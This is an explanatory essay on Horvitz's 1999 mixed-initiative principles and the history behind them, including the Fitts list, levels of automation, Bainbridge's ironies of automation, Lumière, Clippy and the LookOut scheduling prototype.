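# Dividing Tasks Between a Person and an AI Assistant: Horvitz's Principles of Mixed-Initiative Interaction

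## Who should do what: the question and the first answers (1951 to the early 1990s)

In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the computer can start part of a task, take it over or hand it back. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, set out twelve principles for it in 1999, with desktop software in mind. Engineers who design cockpits and control rooms have argued since 1951 about the underlying question of which parts of a job should go to people and which to machines. They call this function allocation. Much of what they said applies to today's AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as files, email or a browser.

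Suppose a client writes to a manager and proposes to meet some time next week. The manager's software assistant can read the message, look up her calendar and send an invitation, but should it do so?

That depends partly on skill. The assistant can compare two calendars in an instant, but only the manager remembers that this client is unhappy and ought to get the first slot on Monday. The relevant measure is relative capability, or how well one party would do this task compared with the other. A program that is excellent in general can still be worse than the manager at placating clients. Availability is whether a party has the time and attention to take the task now, and how much harm waiting or interrupting would do. If the manager is halfway through a presentation, even a sensible question from the assistant is a nuisance. Willingness is whether a party wants to do the task or wants the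 other to do it. The manager may like arranging her own week or hate it. Software has no wishes in the ordinary sense, so the nearest equivalent is what its designers have set it to accept or refuse. The client will hold the manager to the invitation no matter who sends it, so she also needs some oversight, meaning the ability to understand, correct or stop what the assistant does.

The party who is best at a job may not be the one who is free and eager to do it, but the early answers dealt almost entirely with skill.

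### The list of 1951

After the Second World War, American aviation authorities were planning new equipment for air traffic control and wanted to know what the people in the system should do. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, wrote a report on the problem with nine other psychologists, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951). They asked what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people.

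They rated people better at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from many observations to a new principle), and exercising judgement. They rated machines better at five: responding quickly and with force, repeating routine work without tiring, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (which includes computing), and doing many things at once.

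The report gave reasons for its entries. On the human side, it noted that the eye can pick out the flare of a match fifteen miles away on a dark night, and that people recognise their own car under dust, in any light and from any angle, which no instrument of 1951 could do. On the machine side, Fitts cited an experiment in which pilots sat blindfolded and disoriented in the air until the experimenters let them see the instrument panel. They took 1.55 seconds on average to begin levelling the aircraft, and an autopilot would have reacted much sooner. Some entries had less support, and the report said that parts of it were little better than informed opinion. For instance, the suggestion that people cope better than machines with overload relied on the belief that human switchboard operators would have got some calls through in disasters that had knocked out automatic exchanges.

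Read literally, the list assigns comparing calendars to the machine because it is routine computation, and leaves soothing the client to the manager because it takes judgement. But Fitts's comparison covered only "present-day machines", and the report warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later.

The same chapter contains advice that designers quoted less often. People make poor monitors, because long stretches of inactivity leave them bored and inattentive. Fitts therefore wanted machines to check people, reversing the usual arrangement, for example by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Another rule was that the best-informed party should decide, near the place where the information arises. A pilot can see ice forming and fuel running low, so the pilot decides how to fly the aircraft. The ground controller has the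 weather and schedules for a whole region, and so plans the traffic. This rule is more about access to facts than about talent, and it fits the case of the unhappy client fairly well.

### Objections to the comparison

Engineers later nicknamed such tables MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) connects the approach with human engineering's ambition, from the start, to make people perform as reliably as the machines beside them. On that reading, the comparison was never neutral, because it used machines as the standard for judging people.

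Nehemiah Jordan had made a sharper version of the complaint in 1963. In passages quoted in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011), Jordan grants that the facts in the lists are correct but objects to what follows from comparing people with machines at all. To make the comparison, a designer must describe the person's work in terms that also fit a machine. Once that description is exact enough, an engineer can build a device that meets it, and the person is no longer needed. Jordan thought that people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible, so a designer should look for ways in which each makes up for what the other lacks. Success at this is now called complementarity, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Fitts saw the same difficulty, and by 1962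 he was calling his own list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, went further and rejected the question of who does what. They argued that automating one piece of the work changes the rest, because people adapt their skills and routines to the new machine. Dividing tasks by list treats automation as a substitution that leaves the rest of the work unchanged. Suppose the manager's assistant starts to book every meeting. Colleagues learn that requesting a meeting takes no effort and send more requests, her week fills up, and she now spends her time writing rules for the assistant and undoing bookings. Neither task existed when the list was drawn up. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and automation can get along together.

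De Winter and Dodou defend the list by arguing that critics have mistaken a theory for a method. As a theory, the list should explain how designers have divided work, and they find that it does well by the usual tests, such as simplicity and generality. In aviation, robotics and driving, machines mostly gather data and handle routine control, while people diagnose and plan. They also complain that engineers cannot use the idea of complementarity to decide whether to automate a given function, and that no observation could prove the idea wrong.

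That complaint is fair, but the defence leaves much of Dekker and Woods's objection unanswered. They objected to the list as advice, and an accurate description of how work was divided in the past is not advice on how to divide it next. Engineers may also have automated routine work because it was easy to automate, without comparing anybody's skills. The list's entries are also out of date. In 2011 de Winter and Dodou already conceded that computers could learn from data and beat people at recognising faces under some conditions, though they still left judging the larger situation to people. Machines have since taken over much more of the work the list assigned to people.

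### Why the faster party should not do everything

De Winter and Dodou say the list captures one central regularity: "if the machine surpasses the human, the function must be automated". This rule is wrong whenever time is short, even if we know both parties' skills perfectly. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose the manager and the assistant have twenty meetings to book and four briefing notes to write, and would do the work equally well. The assistant takes 2 minutes to book a meeting and 10 to write a note. The manager takes 12 and 15 minutes, respectively. The assistant is faster at both, so under the rule it does all the work, finishing after 20 × 2 + 4 × 10 = 80 minutes while the manager does nothing.

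If she writes the four notes while the assistant books all twenty meetings, she takes 60 minutes and the assistant takes 40, so the whole job takes an hour. If the assistant also writes one of the notes, it works for 50 minutes and she works for 45, so they finish in 50. That is half an hour less than the assistant would need alone, even though she writes notes more slowly than it does. The opposite split would be much slower, because twenty bookings at 12 minutes each would take her four hours.

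Economists call this comparative advantage, and it depends on how much of the other work each party gives up by taking a task. In the time it takes to write one note, the assistant could make five bookings and the manager could make one and a quarter. She takes six times as long as the assistant to make a booking but only one and a half times as long to write a note, so she should start with the notes, where she lags least.

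The result depends on the assistant's time being scarce. If the manager can run a second copy of the software at no cost, the two copies finish everything in 40 minutes without her, and she can cut that to 30 by writing two of the notes herself. Eight copies would finish in 10 minutes, before she could complete a single booking, so her help would save no time. Dividing the work can also take time. If she and the assistant need half an hour of briefing before either can begin, the gain disappears. Fitts touched on the economics in 1951, when he noted that for a fixed budget there is probably one best combination of people and machines, but he left the subject out of the rest of the report.

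### Ten levels between doing and delegating

So far each task has gone entirely to either the person or the machine. Fitts had already sketched arrangements in between, such as automatic control with a human monitor. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) arranged these possibilities on a ten-level scale. They studied undersea vehicles that an operator steers remotely. Nobody could yet build a reliable autonomous robot for such work, so the useful question was how much a computer should help. Here is their scale, applied to the manager's meeting.

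| Level | What happens to the meeting |
|---|---|
| 1 | The manager chooses the time; the computer only sends the invitation. |
| 2 | The computer lists the possible times. |
| 3 | The computer lists the times and suggests one, which she may ignore. |
| 4 | The computer selects one time, and she books it or does not. |
| 5 | The computer selects a time and books it if she approves. |
| 6 | The computer selects a time and tells her early enough for her to stop the booking. |
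| 7 | The computer books the meeting and always tells her afterwards. |
| 8 | The computer books the meeting and tells her only if she asks. |
| 9 | The computer books the meeting and determines whether to tell her. |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to book at all, and whether to tell her. |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important on the scale, though it looks small. At level 5 nothing happens if the manager doesn't answer, but at level 6 the meeting goes ahead. Her silence now counts as consent, so her oversight depends on whether she happens to be reading her messages. From level 8 upwards she may never learn that there was anything to correct. This is full delegation, in which she hands over both the task and the authority to carry it out.

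In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens extended the scale by applying it separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A system can then have a different level of automation at each stage. An assistant might read every calendar and rank the free times without asking, leave the choice to the manager, and then send the invitation automatically. They told designers to choose a level by considering first its effects on the person's workload, awareness and skill, and then the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its errors.

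The scale describes the choices well but doesn't determine which one to make. A high level of automation saves the person effort but leaves them knowing less about what is going on. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined this trade-off by comparing different levels in a simulated control task, on the idea that intermediate levels might keep operators involved. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, still saw little progress on the general problem of balancing the roles.

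### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In the five-page paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined what happens to a person at the upper levels of automation. She wrote about chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck.

Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove him. But designers make errors too, and those errors become part of the plant. A more awkward problem is that the designer still leaves the operator with whatever tasks nobody could work out how to automate. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) had hoped for a partnership in which people set the goals and judge the results while computers do the routine work. But the large control systems of the day already fell short of this, and he described their operators as responsible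 mainly for functions "that it proved infeasible to automate". Bainbridge argues that these leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection, and that designers give little thought to supporting the person who has to handle them.

The operator is usually left with two duties, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skill fades without use, as later experiments confirmed, so an expert who has spent years watching may be no better than a beginner. Yet the operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the work requires more skill than usual.

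The operator also needs knowledge, which fades in the same way because people retrieve best what they use often. Some of that knowledge concerns the current state of the process, so he cannot memorize it in advance. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must step in within seconds lacks that feel and acts on very little information.

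Bainbridge relied on laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The operator therefore needs an alarm to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator write a log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

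The last problem is the hardest to solve. The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions faster and better than the operator, taking more factors into account, so he cannot check each decision as it is made. He can only ask whether the decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to make them, it is unclear what he should judge them by. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". Training is a partial solution, but ironically the most successful systems may need the most expensive operator training, because they rarely need manual intervention and so give their operators the least practice on the job.

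Some steps in Bainbridge's argument have stronger evidence than others. The vigilance finding rests on experiments, while the evidence on operators' attitudes includes the example of a single plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless management was present. De Winter and Dodou point out that much of the argument was already in the 1951 report, where Fitts warned that pilots who rely on the autopilot lose their skill and that a controller cannot take over without a current picture of the traffic. Bainbridge added the order of the steps, which shows that the difficulties reinforce each other and get worse as the automation improves.

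She also did not conclude that plants should return to manual control. If stopping the process costs little, the automatic system should simply stop it. If a failure unfolds in seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough, and if no reliable one exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For cases between these, she suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Calendar mistakes do less harm than reactor failures, but a manager who has not arranged a meeting for a year has also forgotten which clients refuse mornings, and needs that knowledge to spot a bad booking.

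### Changing the division during the task

If a fixed division of work lets skill decay in quiet periods and overloads people in busy ones, the obvious remedy is to change the division during the task. Adaptive automation does this, usually in response to the person's workload. The researcher William Rouse, quoted by de Winter and Dodou, came to the idea by asking why a task should be assigned strictly to a person or a machine when either could do it acceptably.

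Bainbridge describes an early version that Chu and Rouse studied in 1979. If the operator was steering by hand, the computer took over decisions once he had one other item waiting. If an autopilot was steering, the computer took over only once three items were waiting. The rule was based on how much the operator already had to do, regardless of who was better at the decision.

The evidence on whether such help works was mixed. In one cockpit simulation, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot when the surroundings were as complex as a real flight deck, which suggests saving the help for heavy loads. In another study, performance fell with computer aid because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer's. An observation from 1972 is more troubling for the whole idea. The men let the computer do most of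 the task assignment when the load was light, but overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. A rule based only on workload would have given them the most help when they were least willing to take it.

In practice, the person must also know which tasks the computer has taken and how it is handling them. Otherwise the pair will fail as human teams do when nobody is sure who is responsible for a task.

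### Initiative

An adaptive system of this kind still switches by a rule its designer wrote. In a conversation, either side can change the subject, and researchers who built conversational programs needed a word for this. Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the first known use of "mixed-initiative" to Jaime Carbonell in 1970. The definitions researchers now quote most, including Horvitz's from 1999, came decades later. Carbonell's program, SCHOLAR, taught the geography of South America. Earlier teaching programs led the student through a script, but SCHOLAR stored its facts as a network of linked concepts and composed its questions and answers from that network. It could therefore ask the student questions and also answer the student's own, even when the student interrupted to ask them.

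In *Views on Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1997), Traum explained initiative with an analogy from chess and go. Both players take turns, but one may be free to pursue a plan while the other can only answer threats. Similarly, a speaker has the initiative when she can use her turn for her own purposes and does not merely have to respond. An assistant that only answers questions therefore never has the initiative, even if its answers are long.

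Traum had worked on TRAINS, a project at the University of Rochester in which a person and a program planned railway freight together by talking. The user led the first phase, setting the goal, since only the user knew it. The subject matter didn't determine who should lead the second phase, putting the plan together, and the designers gave the lead to the user. The system led the third phase, checking the plan, because it held the data on how long each journey takes and where the obstacles are. This follows the old rule that the best-informed party decides, but the lead now passes back and forth within one conversation. The 1993 version of the program also put its obligations to the user above its own goals. It gave way whenever the user tried to take the lead, and took the lead itself when no question or request was outstanding.

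Jiang and Arkin report that James Allen, who worked on the same project, proposed a general test. Each party should keep asking whether to take the initiative, given its own capability, the other demands on it, and its estimate of what the others can do. The test combines skill and availability in one decision, but it omits willingness, which a program that plans with people has to deal with almost at once.

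Ferguson and Allen (2005), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, give the example of a user who says, "I want to purchase an LCD projector for my class." She may only be reporting a wish, and a suitable reply is "OK." She may be saying that she intends to buy it herself, and a suitable reply is "Good luck with that." Or she may be proposing that she and the system do it together. Their system chooses among these readings from the context and what it has recorded about the user, and where it can, it prefers the third because it is an assistant. It will therefore sometimes start on a purchase she meant to make herself.

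## Interface agents, direct manipulation and the Office Assistant (1994 to 1998)

In the mid-1990s two researchers argued in public about whether ordinary software should ever act without an instruction. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory built software agents, by which she meant programs that learn users' habits and interests and act for them, even while they are busy elsewhere. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which users perform each operation themselves on objects they can see, such as dragging a file into a folder. Their first debate took place in January 1997. That month Microsoft released Office 97 with an animated helper, the Office Assistant, whose default character was a paperclip that became known as Clippy.

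### Maes against Shneiderman

In a 1994 article, in a passage reproduced by Elon University, Maes complained that direct manipulation requires the user to start every task and monitor every event. In a published debate, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), she argued mainly that users' workload was growing. Twenty years earlier, she said, everything on a computer was where its owner had put it. Now the web changed constantly, nobody had organised it, and untrained people had more and more to keep track of. She expected overloaded people to delegate work to software, as they already did to students and secretaries. Her group built an agent called Kasbah that sold second-hand goods. A seller could tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9 and hold out until near the end of two months, and then leave it to negotiate.

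Shneiderman thought designers could reduce users' workload by showing them more at once. Screens of the time held about forty icons, and he wanted 4,000 items or more, arranged so that people could search them by eye. He demonstrated a chart of 4,700 young offenders with some odd lines that his team took for a bug. Each line turned out to be a group of youths whom police had brought in on drug charges on the same day. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns people can spot in a tenth of a second.

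Maes replied that such displays suit trained users and well-organised data. She added that people don't want to do some jobs, however good the tools are. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she said, she wouldn't repair it. Her argument considers whether a person is willing to do a task, which the lists of the 1950s had left out.

Shneiderman argued for predictability using examples from control rooms and cockpits, where operators who can't tell what an automatic system will do next tend to switch it off in an emergency, even if it would have helped. He didn't object to hidden automation if its results were predictable. For example, a computer may scatter a file across a disk, but the user gets the same file back. Maes answered that she worked on problems where errors do little harm, such as recommending web pages, because agents that are always right would be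 very hard to build. This is a large concession, because it makes the case for an agent depend on how much harm its mistakes would do.

Shneiderman considered responsibility the central issue. He thought that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators cause. Maes agreed that people should answer for their agents, but didn't see why this was harder than with other software. However, a seller using Kasbah may learn about a sale only after her agent has made it, whereas someone who presses a button knows what she has done.

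Maes also addressed an objection she associated with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, that agents make their users stupid. She granted that it had some merit. People who never repair their cars never learn how, but they can call a mechanic and learn something else instead. Bainbridge's plant operators could not leave the problem to someone else, because they had to take over when the automation failed.

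Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said an agent needs a good direct manipulation interface alongside it because no agent can predict every film a person might want to see. She also said users must be able to understand, control and bypass the agent. She imagined adding an agent to Shneiderman's film browser to highlight films the user would probably like. Shneiderman said he might have written her last slide himself. Neither wanted cartoon characters. Maes observed that the most successful agents so far were almost invisible, and Shneiderman cited the failure of Microsoft Bob, a 1995 program in which an animated guide showed home users around a picture of a house.

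Shneiderman pleaded for studies of real users doing real tasks, but the debate itself relied on demonstrations and analogies. It also left open the practical question of how an agent that may speak up uninvited should decide when to do so.

### Lumière

Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research had been working on that question since 1993. Their project, Lumière, tried to infer from a person's behaviour in Excel what she was trying to do and whether she would welcome help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how they first tested whether human experts could do this, using what researchers call a Wizard of Oz study. They gave volunteers of varying skill some spreadsheet tasks and told them that an experimental help system would watch and offer advice on a second monitor. The advice actually came from an expert in another room, who could see the volunteer's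 screen but didn't know what the tasks were.

The experts could work out what volunteers wanted, but they found it hard and were usually unsure. Bad advice also did more damage than one might expect, because volunteers took it seriously even when it was irrelevant and started trying the features it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed right, and sent more advice of the same kind. With practice, the experts became more reluctant to step in. They broke their advice into small steps and made it conditional on what the volunteer was trying to do.

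The studies also showed which clues were useful. Someone who opens one menu after another is probably looking for a command, and someone who stops after a burst of activity may be puzzled. Someone who undoes their last action, or closes a dialog box without using it, probably got something they didn't want. The team needed a special version of Excel to get even the raw data, which consisted of single clicks and keystrokes. They wrote a small language for combining these events into patterns, such as a scroll followed by a given number of seconds without any action. They could also adjust the number of seconds to match how fast each person worked.

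A Bayesian network then turned the patterns into probabilities. Such a network is a diagram of causes and effects, with numbers for how likely each effect is given its causes. A program can use it to infer what it can't observe from what it can. In Lumière, a user is more likely to need help if the task is hard or she lacks experience, and a user who needs help is more likely to pause and to search the menus. But a distraction can also make her pause, so a pause alone is weak evidence that she needs help.

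To illustrate how the clues combine with invented numbers, suppose a user needs help 10% of the time. She searches several menus in 60% of the moments when she needs help and 10% of those when she doesn't. She pauses in 50% of the moments when she needs help and 20% of those when she doesn't. After a pause alone, the probability that she needs help is (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 22%. After a menu search alone, it is 40%. After both, it is about 63%, assuming the two behaviors are linked only through her need for help. Lumière also gave old clues less weight. Experts specified how long each clue should count in full and how quickly its influence should then fade, sometimes as a half-life measured in the user's later actions.

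The network covered about forty kinds of problem. If the user typed a question, the program combined evidence from her words and her actions. To model expertise, the team asked experts how likely each problem was for users at different levels, and let users state their own level. The program also kept a profile across sessions of the tasks a user had completed and the help topics she had read. Lumière thus estimated the user's skill, which is one half of relative capability, but never compared it with its own.

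Lumière calculated separately what help the user needed and how likely she was to want any at that moment. It offered unrequested help only when the probability that she wanted it passed a threshold. In the prototype, the user mostly set this threshold herself, though in 1999 Horvitz worked out how to derive such a threshold from costs and benefits. *Lumiere Project* describes the user's control as a slider that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more" and appeared with every piece of unrequested advice. The advice came in a small window that did not interrupt her typing. If she ignored it, the window displayed a brief apology and closed, and the program did not offer help again until its estimate of her most likely problem changed.

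All this looks sensible, but Horvitz and colleagues gave no figures for how often the prototype guessed right or whether it saved anyone time.

### What shipped in Office 97

Office 97 contained only part of Lumière. In their 1998 paper, the researchers listed the parts that were missing. They were still working with the Office division at the time and hoped to add more.

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
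|---|---|---|
| Problems covered | About 40 | Up to thousands in each program, in less depth |
| Actions used as evidence | Patterns over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with the evidence from actions | Analysed separately |
| User's expertise | Stated level and lasting profile | Ignored |
| Unrequested help | When the probability of wanting it passed the user's threshold | When a simple rule applied |

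The Bayesian part remained, but it worked only when the user asked for help. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office 97, gave an example in the Microsoft blog post *More about learning from the past*. If someone clicked Print, then Cancel, then Print again, and then clicked on the character, it would suggest help with printing. The unrequested tips came from separate rules that the Office team had added. Horvitz recalls that when his group heard of this plan, they immediately worried that the tips would distract people.

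Sinofsky gives a different account in the Clippy chapter of his memoir, *Hardcore Software*. He writes that the hardest part was deciding when the Assistant should step in, and that the AI methods of the time were inadequate because Office had too many commands. He was hurt when the researcher behind the Bayesian technology told a journalist that Office had used too little of it.

Horvitz's account of what triggered the tips has better support than Sinofsky's. *In praise of Bayes*, a 2000 article, also attributes the unprompted appearances to a non-Bayesian method, though it quotes Horvitz and may have relied on him. Sinofsky's own earlier post is stronger evidence, because it describes the statistical model as a way of responding to a click. But Sinofsky may be right that more of Lumière would not have saved the Assistant. Nobody shipped the full system, and even human experts watching the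 screen had misled people.

### Why people disliked it

The most famous complaint concerns the paperclip's offer to help with letters. When a user typed "Dear" and a name and pressed Return, it appeared and remarked that she seemed to be writing a letter, which was usually true. Horvitz and colleagues distinguish a goal, the task someone is working on, from a need, help that would save her time or effort. The trigger usually identified the goal correctly but didn't take the need into account. A user who accepted the offer got a complicated series of forms with options that mostly went unused. Sinofsky calls the "Dear" trigger the real mistake. The team had thought it harmless because Word already advertised the letter feature in a yellow bar across the top of the screen, but a bar is much easier to ignore than an animated character.

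Repetition made the bad timing worse. SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy* cites a Microsoft engineer, Chris Pratley, who said that the Assistant was optimised for first-time use. It kept no lasting profile of which features a user already knew or kept refusing, so a tip that helped once could become a nuisance when repeated. Early testing gave little warning of this, perhaps because a test session can't reproduce months of the same suggestion. Sinofsky remembers a good deal of praise from test users.

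Dismissing a tip also took effort. Horvitz had hoped that later versions would adopt Lumière's windows, which users did not have to dismiss. The Office team also used the character for routine messages, such as asking whether to save a file, so people saw it when they had no use for advice. Users could turn it off, as Microsoft (2011) pointed out in a column for programmers, but few users change default settings, whereas Lumière put its slider in the same window that interrupted them.

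It is harder to say how much of the hostility was aimed at the character itself. Luke Swartz, a Stanford student, interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different agents to find out whether the idea or its execution was at fault. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, he concluded that the paperclip was "almost a textbook case of what not to do", which leaves open the possibility that a better agent could work. Some people liked the Assistant as it was. In a comment on Hardcore Software, a former member of the team recalls meeting support staff at a San Francisco investment bank who all had the Assistant on their screens and had picked a cat, dolphin or robot, although the bank's chief information officer was furious about it.

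Other parts of Clippy's reputation are inaccurate. The Los Angeles Times reported that Office used a person's past experience and mouse movements to offer help, which describes Lumière much better than the product. Horvitz was more modest, telling Salon (1997) that the Assistant guessed what a question meant from its keywords.

Clippy also remained available for about six years after its reported removal in 2001. Dyck (2001), in *Microsoft Gives Clippy the Ax*, reported that Office XP would not include the Assistant, but Microsoft (2001) had announced only that it would be off by default. Microsoft did much to spread the story of Clippy's removal. The angry user complaints in WNYC Studios' *Mr. Clippy* (2001) come from a website that the company sponsored to promote Office XP.

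Horvitz continued to pursue unrequested help. His 1999 paper opens with the dispute over agents and direct manipulation, and its twelve principles are an attempt to combine the two.

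## Horvitz's twelve principles and the LookOut scheduling assistant (1999)

By 1999 Horvitz thought the dispute over agents and direct manipulation had driven researchers apart even though each side had something the other needed. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, he warned designers against building complicated reasoning software to patch a bad interface, and against doing without automation where it would save people real work. He thought existing agents had four main faults. They guessed badly at what users wanted, took too little account of the costs and benefits of acting, acted at the wrong moment, and gave users few chances to start the service themselves or correct its results. Most of the twelve principles address one of these faults.

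Horvitz's testbed was LookOut, a prototype that added automatic scheduling to Microsoft Outlook, an email and calendar program. Outlook worked mostly by direct manipulation, so to turn a message into an appointment, a user had to find the calendar button, search for the right day, enter the times and type in a subject. LookOut tried to do all this from the text of the message.

### One message in LookOut

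Suppose the manager from the earlier example opens an email, sent last night, in which a colleague suggests that they "grab lunch tomorrow" to discuss the budget. When LookOut detects the new message on the screen, it first estimates whether she wants to schedule anything, then works out what to put in the calendar.

The first phase uses a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Horvitz's team trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling and half not. They used a linear support vector machine, which gives each feature of the text a weight and adds up the weights to determine which side of a dividing line the message falls on. They also added text features chosen for this task. The classifier outputs the probability that the reader will want to see her calendar or schedule something because of the message, whereas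 such classifiers normally label documents by topic.

LookOut then compares this probability with two thresholds, which it calculates from how good or bad each possible outcome would be. If the probability is below the lower threshold, LookOut does nothing. If it is between the two, LookOut asks the manager whether she would like help, and if it is above the higher one, LookOut starts the second phase without asking.

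In the second phase, LookOut looks for a date and time, counting from the day the colleague sent the message. He wrote yesterday, so "tomorrow" means today. The program also recognizes common expressions about time, including meals, so it can place "grab lunch" around midday. It opens her calendar, fills in an appointment and displays it. She corrects any errors and saves the appointment.

Even when LookOut was most confident, "going ahead" therefore meant only preparing a draft that the user had to save. This is about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. A wrong guess took some of the user's attention and a few clicks, but it didn't affect anyone else.

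The client's request to meet "some time next week" is harder to handle because it doesn't name a day. In such cases, LookOut opens the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month it can identify, which here is next week. The manager, who knows this client's mood, then chooses the day, but LookOut leaves the choice to her only because the text is vague.

### The twelve principles

Two of the principles govern whether the software should help. Principle 1 is that automation must offer real value beyond what users can achieve by direct manipulation. LookOut was meant to do this by replacing a series of steps with one click or none. Principle 4 is that a program should weigh the costs, benefits and uncertainties of an action before taking it, as LookOut did with its thresholds.

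Two more principles concern what the user wants. Under principle 2, designers should accept that the program will often be unsure of the user's goal and have it reason with that uncertainty. This is why LookOut's first phase produces a probability instead of a yes or no. Principle 5 is to ask the user when an important doubt remains, while taking into account that the question may bother her needlessly. LookOut asks when the probability is in the middle range, where neither silence nor action is clearly right.

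Principle 3 is to time a service around what the user is attending to, and to postpone it if a later moment would distract her less. LookOut waited to offer help until she had probably finished reading a message, so it waited longer when the message was longer.

Horvitz expected wrong guesses, and three of his principles limit the damage they do. Principle 6 is that users should be able to start or stop the service directly and easily. LookOut kept a small icon in the corner of the screen, and users could click it to start the scheduling service even if the program had failed to offer it. In manual mode, LookOut did not act until the user clicked, but she could point at the icon to read what the program would do with the current message. She could also have a red check mark appear there whenever LookOut would have acted in an automatic mode. A cautious user could see how often she agreed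 with the program's judgement before she let it act automatically.

Principle 7 is to limit the harm done by poor guesses, for example by withdrawing an offer after a while and by letting the user refuse in a natural way. This was clearest in LookOut's most sociable mode, in which an animated character spoke its offers aloud and listened for the reply. The user could accept by saying "sure" or "do it". If the user answered "nah" or "go away", or closed the message, the character nodded and vanished. If the user didn't respond, it made an apologetic gesture and left. It stayed longer when the program estimated that the user was likely to want the service, and longer still if the program detected sounds of thinking such as "hmmm". Neither Maes nor Shneiderman had wanted cartoon characters, but this one was optional.

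Principle 8 is to match the precision of the help to the program's certainty, because doing less but getting it right saves the user from undoing mistakes. LookOut's week view is the main example. Horvitz says that even a wrong guess left the user in roughly the right part of the calendar.

The last four principles are about working together over time. Principle 9 is to assume that users will often want to complete or refine the program's output. LookOut applies this by producing a draft the user can edit. Principle 10 calls for socially appropriate behaviour. Horvitz's model was a courteous butler who occasionally makes a useful suggestion and notices when his employer is too busy to reply. Principle 11 is that the program should remember recent interactions so that the user can refer to them naturally. For example, the manager might say "move the one we just made to Friday", though Horvitz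 describes no feature of LookOut that could have handled that request.

Principle 12 is to keep learning by observing the user. After its initial training, LookOut kept collecting examples. If the calendar was used within a set time after a message appeared, LookOut stored the message as relevant to scheduling. The user could set a timetable for retraining the classifier on the new examples. Collecting examples this way spared users from labeling messages, but some labels must have been wrong, since people open their calendars for many reasons. Horvitz does not explain whether LookOut also counted the times it had opened the calendar itself. If it did, it was partly learning from its own guesses, much as experts in the Lumière study had given bad advice and then been encouraged by users' reactions to it.

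Some of the principles conflict. Asking the user a question resolves a doubt (principle 5) but takes their attention (principle 3), and a vague answer may satisfy principle 8 but help too little to satisfy principle 1. Horvitz does not rank the principles, so in practice designers have to settle such conflicts with principle 4, because it is the only one that puts the different drawbacks on a common scale.

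Principle 6 is also one-sided, since it lets the user stop the program but not the reverse. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) asks whether a program should be able to stop a person's operation if it expects a bad outcome. Fitts had wanted machines to check air traffic controllers in a similar way. Jiang and Arkin, writing about teams of people and robots, define initiative as mixed only if each member has the authority to step in and take control from the other. LookOut probably wouldn't meet that definition, because it could start a task without an instruction but had no authority to take one over from the user. That limit seems right for a calendar program.

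### What the paper measured

Horvitz reports no figures for how much time LookOut saved or how often it guessed correctly. The paper's only data are on timing, from "several users" whose scheduling the team recorded to learn how long people read a message before acting on it. His argument that LookOut reduced effort rests on comparing the steps a user needs with and without it. The argument is convincing for correct guesses, but opening an unwanted calendar adds work, and without an error rate readers cannot tell which happened more often.

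LookOut was better known than this evidence suggests. Microsoft's web page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* includes a 1998 national television commercial in which Horvitz demonstrates the system recognising intentions and choosing when to speak. The commercial can show that LookOut worked on at least one message, but not how it handled the rest of an inbox.

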